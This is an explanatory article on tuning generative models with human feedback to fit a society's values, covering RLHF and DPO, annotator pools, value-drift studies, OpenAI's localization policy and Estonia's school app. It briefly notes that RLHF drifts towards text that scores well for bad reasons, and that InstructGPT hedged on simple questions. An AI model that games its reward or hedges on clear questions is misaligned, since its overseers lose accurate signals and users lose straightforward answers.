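# Fine-tuning generative models on human feedback to match the values of the society where they are deployed

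## What is being adapted, and how training on human feedback works

Developers mostly release generative models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as one product for the whole world. A developer can train such a model further on judgements from people in one country or community, so that its answers fit what those people consider proper and right. These judgements, called human feedback, are ratings, rankings or choices between two answers to the same question, and the people who supply them are called annotators. Adapting a model to a society uses the same method that developers first used to make models more helpful and less harmful in general.

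*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that wishes them strength from their faith. Others want a secular reply, such as that healing takes time, and might find the religious one presumptuous. The model has to reply without knowing which this user prefers. If it tactfully leaves religion out, it has given the secular reply. If it first asks about the user's beliefs, it is asking a grieving stranger a question that many people would not ask. A provider can let users set a preference, or infer one from earlier conversations, but it still needs a default for the first message from someone new. If the provider does not choose that default, it will depend on what the training data happened to contain.

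Knowing a user's country is also not enough to predict which answers they would want. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about the answers they would want to everyday prompts, and preferences varied widely within every country.

### Language, knowledge, norms, values and law

Localization, the software industry's word for fitting a product to one place, covers several jobs. In the bereavement case, language means offering condolences in fluent Hindi. Cultural knowledge means knowing facts, for instance that many Hindu families hold a ceremony on the thirteenth day after a death. A local norm is a shared expectation about conduct, such as whether one may ask a widow how her husband died. Values are what people consider important or right, such as whether comfort should come from God, or whether a mourner's first duty is to herself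 or to her household. Law binds people whatever they prefer, and it can differ within a country, as in India, which applies different inheritance rules to Hindus and Muslims.

A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate several models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, excelled on Chinese entities (dishes, places, works) and social norms, but trailed the American GPT-4o on cultural commonsense, meaning everyday things locals take for granted. Of the five kinds of question, only the one labelled "opinion" comes close to testing values, and it covers subjective interpretations of cultural entities. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of whose values a model's advice reflects. A model might accurately explain why a family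 arranges its daughter's marriage, then base its advice to the daughter on assumptions the whole family would reject.

The distinction also determines what kind of data a developer needs. The developer can answer most questions of fact and law from reference works, but has to ask people about norms and values, because these exist in people's judgements.

Much of this field compares the values of whole societies using the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world on religion, family, politics and work in waves since the early 1980s. The last completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 cases from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page.

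The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the description that accompanies the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The second runs from survival values, where people put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, where they put individual autonomy first, including freedom from obligations to relatives when planning their lives. The two replies to the bereaved user differ on the first dimension. A reply that advised taking a month away from everyone would differ on the second dimension from one that advised seeing to the family's income first.

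According to a web page at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, the two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance across ten indicators. That figure describes differences between countries, so a provider cannot use it to tell how much two people in the same country differ. Ten indicators also leave out much of what people care about. The World Values Survey's commentary on its map is not neutral, since it describes the general drift towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression". A society that does not want to move in that direction may find the map a strange way to measure its values.

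### From raw text to a tuned model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, largely from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no consistent way of answering questions.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts, each paired with the answer it should give. The idea of adapting a model to a society started at this stage. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) describe work at OpenAI on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. They chose eight sensitive topics, including health, terrorism, relationships and human appearance, and wrote a position on each. Their position on appearance was that the model should oppose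 unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects and 10 on topics where the model had done poorly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer supplied answers of 40 to 340 words. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes of training text for GPT-3.

These texts were written as examples, without anyone choosing between answers, and people rated the models' answers only after the tuning, to test the result. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The tuned models scored significantly higher than the originals, especially at the largest size, and also higher than control models tuned on ordinary good prose. On most tests of general ability, they stayed within one percentage point of the originals.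 Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 texts, so the effect extended beyond the examples.

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the company's announcement of the work, concluded that AI systems operating in society "must be adapted to that society", and asked who should be consulted. For the experiment, the researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, had consulted mainly US law, human-rights law and their own judgement, and they acknowledged using a US perspective. Their position against diagnosing illness, for instance, relies on a Californian licensing rule, so one of the values the model was trained on came partly from the law of one state. Their raters measured whether the model fitted the written positions, but did not assess whether any society held them.

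Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the later stages of training use comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks a preference. Each comparison of two answers yields a preference pair, made up of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for this approach with InstructGPT, also developed at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers to prompts. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for comparisons. For the comparisons, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

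The pairs train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73 percent of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 predicts 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the annotators' choices by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

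The formula assumes that each answer has one score for everybody. The religious reply therefore gets the same lead of 1 whether each annotator mildly prefers it and sometimes picks the other, or 73 in 100 always insist on it and 27 always object.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards text that scores well for bad reasons, since the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer *y*, the goal is:

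$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The larger β is, the closer the new model stays to the original.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The goal above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the two models: r equals β times log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly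 from a preference pair, with *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model still has the pair in the wrong order relative to its starting point.

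Suppose that, of the two replies to the bereaved user, annotators in a devout community prefer the religious one. In this invented example, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the religious reply a log-probability of −42 and the secular reply −38. The secular reply is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely.

| Moment in training | Religious reply (log-prob.) | Secular reply (log-prob.) | Value inside σ | Loss | Likelier reply |
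|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | secular, 55 times |
| Part way | −40.5 | −39.5 | 0.1 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.3 | 0.554 | secular, 2.7 times |
| Later | −37 | −43 | 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.0 | 0.313 | religious, about 400 times |

In the middle row, the loss has fallen by a fifth, but the model is still more likely to give the answer that the annotators rejected. The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model, so a developer who watches only the loss could wrongly conclude that the model's default has changed.

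In the last row, the value inside σ is 1.0, which corresponds to a 73 percent preference. If 73 of every 100 annotators chose the religious reply and 27 the secular one, the loss would be lowest at this value, and the finished model would give the religious reply about 400 times as often as the secular one. With β at 0.5 and the same votes, the secular reply would remain more likely, by a factor of about seven. The annotators' judgements are the same in both cases, so an engineering setting (β) and the starting model determine which community's preferred reply the model gives more often.

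### Where a model's default values come from

In a survey of the contractors who annotated data for InstructGPT, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About nine in ten had a university degree, and nobody was 65 or older. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project whose annotators were "more likely to be White and American".

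Annotators' nationality is a poor guide to what they teach a model, though. A Bangladeshi annotator following American instructions may pass on the values in those instructions more than Bangladeshi ones. OpenAI selected the InstructGPT contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore said that the model had learned their own preferences too, along with those of the customers who supplied the prompts. They had also told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

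*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was the first close look at how the whole process changes a model's fit with different countries. The study covered nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and compared each stage of training with the one before. To study opinions, it used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely the models' answer probabilities matched each country's responses. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 matched US opinion 0.3 percent better than Jordanian opinion; afterwards the difference was 4.5 percent. The difference between US and Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1 percent. Llama 2 initially matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 percent better than US opinion, but after fine-tuning it matched US opinion 3.5 percent better. The differences between the US and Germany and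 between the US and Australia did not change significantly.

The same study shows that fine-tuning can affect a model's language skills differently from its values. Fine-tuning improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, partly because training sets that were supposed to be in English accidentally included other languages, which made up 13.1 percent of the examples in one set. The study also tested dialects by having models guess the secret word in a recorded word game. Before fine-tuning, all models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Fine-tuning improved the results for all three, but widened the gap between dialects from about 1 percent to as much as 17.1 percent.

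These were small models from 2023, and three of the four finished chatbots were trained on preference ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. The study showed that the fit with the United States had grown, but not whether annotators were the cause, and one result was evidence against this. The reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll), but the chatbot kept the ranking it had from pre-training.

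Later work has looked at earlier stages of training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 550 contested questions at each step of training. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in stance, and did so quickly. One popular set of example conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Another set, made up of machine-written examples, pushed the same model towards supporting immigration. Developers had assembled both sets to teach models to follow instructions.

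Preference training on two standard datasets then changed little, although one method moved support for climate action by 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and took the same side. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO added as much as 53 points to a stance that the model already favoured. It moved a model only part of the way towards a stance that the model had disfavoured (the middle row of the table), and RLHF with its usual penalty hardly moved it. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model values, provided that the two answers differ in the value at stake.

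Commercial models may behave similarly. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team gave pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models behaved very much like the released products on safety tests. The team warned against assuming the same of other model families, and safety tests do not measure cultural values.

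Pre-training also influences the reward model, which is supposed to represent the annotators' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models under identical conditions. The gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then, models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

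That number and the 80 texts that changed GPT-3 seem at odds because the two experiments measured different things. Solaiman and Dennison wrote answers about chosen topics and tested the model on those topics. Christian and colleagues looked for a general leaning that their preference data did not address directly. A small dataset on specific topics can change what a model says about them while leaving its other answers as they were after pre-training. Solaiman and Dennison also suspected that their method worked by drawing out text already in GPT-3's training data, and expected it to work less well for cultures that the data barely represents. All 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested still leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values when they answered in English.

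## Deciding which behaviour may follow local values

A developer who wants to correct that lean for one country must first decide how much of the model's behaviour a society may change. Some behaviour should be the same everywhere, such as refusing to help someone build a bomb. Some has to follow local law, and some can follow local norms. The developer can leave the rest to the user. An ordinary request tends to fall into several of these classes at once.

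### Six requests

| Request | Fixed everywhere | Follows local law or norms | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do I wear to a colleague's funeral? | Nothing beyond honesty | The custom of the mourners (norm) | Whether to follow the custom |
| Draw me a map of Kashmir | That India, Pakistan and China each control part of it | How a published map may show the border (law) | Which place names to use |
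| I'm 15 and gay. Should I tell my parents? | Protecting the child's safety; not calling homosexuality an illness | Legal risks, helplines (law); how families tend to react (norm) | Whether and when to tell them |
| Write a joke about the Prophet | No incitement against believers | Blasphemy rules (law); what people find offensive (norm) | Taste in satire |
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | It does not | The vaccination schedule (law); whose word parents trust (norm) | How much detail to give |
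| Give me a recipe for beef stew | How much alcohol remains after cooking | Whether the standard recipe has wine in it (norm) | Wine or no wine |

Someone could dispute nearly every row. For the funeral, it is hard to identify the right community. Hindu mourners in India usually wear white and many Indian Christians wear black, so a model that knows only the user's country can still give a guest the wrong advice about what to wear. For the stew, a model in Saudi Arabia could reasonably start from a version without wine. But if the user asks for a French dish by name and the model drops the wine without saying so, it has made a choice that belonged to the user.

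Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that departs from the official one, which shows all of Kashmir as Indian. A provider can show users in India the official border and state beside it who controls each part of Kashmir. If the authorities also object to that statement, obeying the law conflicts directly with stating the facts. Factual questions about vaccines have the same answers in every country, but some Muslim parents ask whether their religion allows them to accept a vaccine that contains pork gelatine. A model that treated every question about vaccines as factual would lecture these parents about safety instead of addressing their religious concern.

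The teenager's question is harder because "following local norms" can mean two things. The model can treat the norms as facts about the teenager's surroundings. Where telling the family could lead to a beating or an arrest, good advice is more cautious than it would be in Amsterdam, although the adviser's values are the same in both places. Or the model can adopt the norms and tell the teenager that such feelings are shameful. Few people object to the first approach, which requires cultural knowledge, so the dispute is about the second. Some parents in every society would also say that a chatbot should not advise their child on this at all.

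In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed dividing this authority into three tiers. The outermost tier holds the restrictions imposed by national or international law. The organization that provides the model adds its own limits within those, and each user then adapts the model to their own preferences within both. Kirk and colleagues wanted outer bounds because unlimited personalization carries risks for the user, such as dependence on the model, and for society, such as polarization. The scheme works well for the stew example. It is less helpful to the teenager in a country that punishes homosexuality, because that law would sit in the tier that nobody may override. The scheme also has no separate tier for unwritten norms.

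### What OpenAI allows to vary

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. Nobody can override the root rules, and only OpenAI can set or change the system rules, for instance for younger users. Instructions from developers who build on the model come next, then those from users. Guidelines come last. They are defaults that a user can change without saying so explicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted swearing. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change.

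In February 2026 the company explained how these rules apply to whole countries. Governments had told it that they wanted systems built with them and for their circumstances, beyond mere translation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets two groups of limits on such adaptation. The first group, the red lines, covers every use of its models:

- OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms, among them violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance.
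- It will not allow their use for large-scale or targeted exclusion or manipulation, or for eroding people's part in civic life.
- It will protect individuals' privacy.

The second group covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to reliable information relevant to their safety. OpenAI may adapt a model's wording and manner to a country, but the adaptation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A model tuned for a country where many parents are hesitant about vaccines may discuss them more gently, but it may not present whether they cause autism as an open question. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to label anything added.

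Under the Model Spec, localization must never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February post, which is based on the Model Spec, repeats the rule without the exception, although its next point covers legally required omissions. If a country banned material favourable to gay rights, an account of the subject without that material would have a different balance of facts, even if the omission were labelled. OpenAI could not obey that law and also keep its promise about balance, if the promise is read literally.

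A more charitable reading is that "localization" in the post means adaptation by choice, and that legal orders are a separate matter. Under this reading the two documents agree, but the promise is narrower. OpenAI will not distort the facts to please a country, but it will remove what the law requires and tell users that something is missing. This still helps users, because they know to look for the information elsewhere. The promise about additions protects them less, because it seems to allow a government to require its own account of a disputed event, provided that the answer labels it.

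It matters more which products the promises cover. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages organizations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the second group of principles, but does not require it. This would appear to include a ministry or school system with its own version. On the day the policy came out, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates, possibly with content restrictions. The red lines would apply to that version, but the rule about substance and balance apparently would not. OpenAI responds in the Model Spec that users can always turn to its consumer products. That helps people who have reason to compare the two versions, but is less useful to a pupil whose school supplies the app.

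OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Fine-tuning can change what a model presents as fact without any system message, so the general rule on localization is the more important safeguard. OpenAI's models do not always follow the written rules. In tests the company released in March 2026, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

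### The Estonian school app

The only national pilot OpenAI named in its policy is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, and it has so far mostly avoided the contested questions. The app is part of AI Leap, a programme that the Estonian state and private companies fund equally, with €4 million for the pilot year. The pilot covers all 154 Estonian upper secondary schools.

A case study by Apolitical, an online network for public servants, describes how the app differs from ordinary ChatGPT. When a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks questions, such as what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, including prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the team continually tests the app against them. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, told GovInsider's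 *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that students use such tools almost as diaries. Safety advice therefore has to name Estonia's emergency number, 112, and local youth services, where a generic model might suggest calling 911. The same article says the team refines the app's system instructions, which is a different method from training on Estonian preference pairs.

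The changes thus concern language, curriculum, teaching method and emergency services, but even these involve values. The criteria are based on the view that working towards an answer is worth more than getting one. Adults hold this view on the students' behalf, though the 900 or so students who tried the app early reportedly liked being asked questions. OpenAI's policy lets localization change language freely, but in Estonia the choice of language is a political question, because about a quarter of the people speak Russian as their first language and the state is moving all schooling into Estonian.

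Reports of how many students use the app differ. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its service reached over 20,000 Estonian students. According to Fintech Baltic, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said in the same month that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the app. In March, 7,700 students had active accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether the app improves learning.

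AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, and lists twelve risks from it. One is that an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. Another is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside company may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Visak made a similar point about foreign models to Plantera, in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*: "This technology is the face of its makers." The people who localized the app evidently think localization has not removed this problem.

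### Local values or a universal floor

The case for following local values begins with the fact that a provider chooses whose norms its users get even if it refuses to adapt its model. Any reply to the bereaved user in the previous section, for example, takes some position on religion. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3, two researchers made this choice, drawing partly on Californian licensing rules. A country that asks for a different default is asking to change values the model already has.

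In their 2024 paper *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a theory that supports this case. In their account, people decide how to act largely by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Communities maintain norms by approving of people who follow them and punishing people who do not. A norm can be arbitrary, like the colour of mourning clothes, and still matter a great deal because everyone relies on it. Norms also differ between settings within one society, so a model that writes comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints. If the theory is right, there is no single correct way for models to behave.

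However, the theory only explains how norms hold. A norm of shunning gay teenagers holds in the same way as a norm of wearing white, so a developer needs another basis for choosing which to follow. The lack of a neutral default also doesn't make all defaults equally good. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within countries, so tuning a model to a country replaces a foreign company's norms with those of the local majority. A dissenter may find the majority's norms harder to escape, since she already lives among the people who hold them. Defenders of local values can reply that she can tell the model what she prefers. That works for an adult who wants wine in the stew, but it works badly for a fifteen-year-old who has never heard that a different answer exists.

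The case for a minimum standard in every society is that it protects minorities, who lose most when a model repeats what the majority thinks of them. Human rights can supply that standard because they are meant to hold whatever the majority thinks. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against, so a provider that builds on it can claim broader consent than one that relies on its own opinion.

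Critics answer that particular people wrote the human rights floor, too. Eight states abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, among them Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Defenders point to drafters from Lebanon, China and India, and add that governments asking for cultural exceptions rarely consult the people who would live under them. But human rights also leave some questions to local judgment. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that mocked Christian beliefs, partly because it thought national authorities were better placed to judge what would offend people in heavily Catholic Tyrol. A provider that took human rights as its floor would still have to decide whether its model should write the joke about the Prophet.

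Factual accuracy is a firmer minimum standard, up to a point, because local values don't change what a vaccine does. But OpenAI's rule also protects the balance of facts, and an account of the Algerian war that seems balanced to readers in Paris may seem lopsided to readers in Algiers, even if every sentence in it is true.

People who want models to follow local values and people who want a minimum standard that applies everywhere disagree about fewer requests than their arguments suggest. Neither side has reason to want one global rule for funeral clothes, for example. They disagree when following a local norm would make the model harm or mislead the person it is talking to. In those cases the argument for a universal minimum is stronger, because that person often had no say in the norm. When nobody is harmed or misled, a single worldwide default has little advantage other than being cheaper.

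### Who can speak for a society

Once a provider accepts that some behaviour may follow a society's values, it needs a source for those values, and the possible sources often disagree. In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down the ban on gay sex, holding that constitutional morality outranks majority opinion. In 2023 the Indian government opposed same-sex marriage before the same court, while polls showed the public divided. The behaviour of a model tuned to "Indian values" on this subject would depend heavily on whether the developer consulted the court, the government or the public.

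A constitution is public, slow to change and usually protective of minorities. The team behind the Swiss model Apertus drew on Switzerland's constitutional values for its Swiss AI Charter. But constitutions give little guidance on funerals or recipes, and some include rights that the state ignores. A government can sign a contract and, in a democracy, be voted out, but it is also a party to many of the disputes that a model has to answer questions about, especially those over borders.

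Representative surveys include people who dislike their government, if they are not afraid to tell a pollster so, but the answers are quick reactions to questions that somebody else chose. A deliberative assembly gives a few dozen or a few hundred citizens, usually chosen by lot, time to hear evidence and argue before they decide. Its conclusions are better considered, but it is slow and expensive, and the organizers pick the experts. Users know the product best and supply feedback all the time, but they do not represent the country. People affected by an answer, such as the parents of the gay teenager or the neighbours who would hear the joke, may never use the model.

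It makes sense to consult different sources for different questions. Constitutions and rights law are suited to setting limits, and surveys or assemblies to identifying norms within those limits. Users can judge tone. The government's authority is clearest where it has made a law, and weakest when it claims to know what its citizens feel. Estonia used none of these five sources in pure form, since psychologists and a foundation wrote most of the rules.

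### Two attempts to ask the public

Two experiments put the question to ordinary people. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a charter, a written list of principles that the company calls a constitution. An AI judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human annotator, uses the charter to choose between answers. Anthropic wrote the first charter itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write another.

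The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not track. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started from 21 examples written by the researchers, had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, and ended with 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests for things a charter cannot bring about, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

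To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group *g* that agrees:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74. If 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other support it, the score is only 0.57, although, with the first group twice as large, 83 percent of all participants agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own charter, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then reworded each one as an instruction to the judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

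*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI alignment methods, objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula was meant to prevent that, and it does give a large dissenting group something close to a veto. But the objection is right for small minorities, because the formula protects only the groups that the sorting finds. Suppose a religious minority makes up 3 percent of each group, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.94 and passes easily.

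About half the ideas in the public's charter also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the charter. The models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed slightly, but the difference was barely significant, and the paper labels that measure inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

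On political questions, the model trained on the public's charter gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Americans had asked for an impartial assistant, which would not answer an opinion poll as they do. This is a problem for any project that takes the World Values Survey as its target, because what people believe can differ from what they want a model to do.

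The experiment covered one country, did not directly measure how well either model followed its charter, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected judgements from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ and explained their choices, but did not write principles. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

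People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, on different material, so 80 percent looks high for prompts chosen to divide people. Part of the agreement may come from the ranking model, which had been trained on data about human preferences and may have interpreted the rules to fit popular views. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

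OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these gaps suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not show the final proposals to the participants. It was also less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that are fixed everywhere. Because OpenAI used the answers from all 19 countries to revise one set of defaults, the study could not show which defaults should differ between countries. The company left developing multiple sets of defaults, reflecting different value systems, for future work.

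## Recruiting the people who give feedback

A developer who wants judgements from a society's members must first define who the members are. Citizenship gives the clearest list, and citizens are usually the people who can vote on the laws a model must follow. But roughly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so a model tuned there on citizens' judgements would mostly serve people the developer hadn't asked. Counting residents includes migrants but excludes the diaspora, some of whom still take part in family decisions at home. Defining members by language includes the diaspora but excludes linguistic minorities, such as Estonia's Russian speakers. It also includes people from other countries, so a French-language sample could come largely from Kinshasa and Montreal.

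The people likely to use a model are the easiest to reach, and its answers affect them most directly. But in most countries they are younger and more urban than the population as a whole, and about a quarter of the world's people are not online.

Whom to recruit depends partly on what the annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, give evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have authority to settle how the model behaves. Anyone who follows instructions well can extend a designer's judgement, and a well-informed emigrant can give evidence about funeral customs. In Coyne's view, annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to giving them that authority,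 which developers seldom do explicitly.

Whatever the definition, a developer usually has to apply it by asking a question on a form. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) recommends asking for the country where a person has lived longest or was born, because a recent migrant's current address is weak evidence of the values she grew up with. The paper considers nationality less reliable, since some crowd workers have several and may report the one that earns the highest wages.

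### The early contractor pools

The first RLHF projects recruited workers more for carefulness than for representativeness. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors but, to save money, usually had only one judge each comparison, so nobody could tell where the others would have disagreed. To check whether the reward model had merely learned these people's quirks, the researchers trained it on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested it on the choices of the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that accuracy fell only from 72.4 percent on the first group to 69.6 percent on the second. But all the contractors had come through the same two suppliers and passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

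In some projects, some workers supplied far more of the feedback than others. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed and so gave their preferences more weight.

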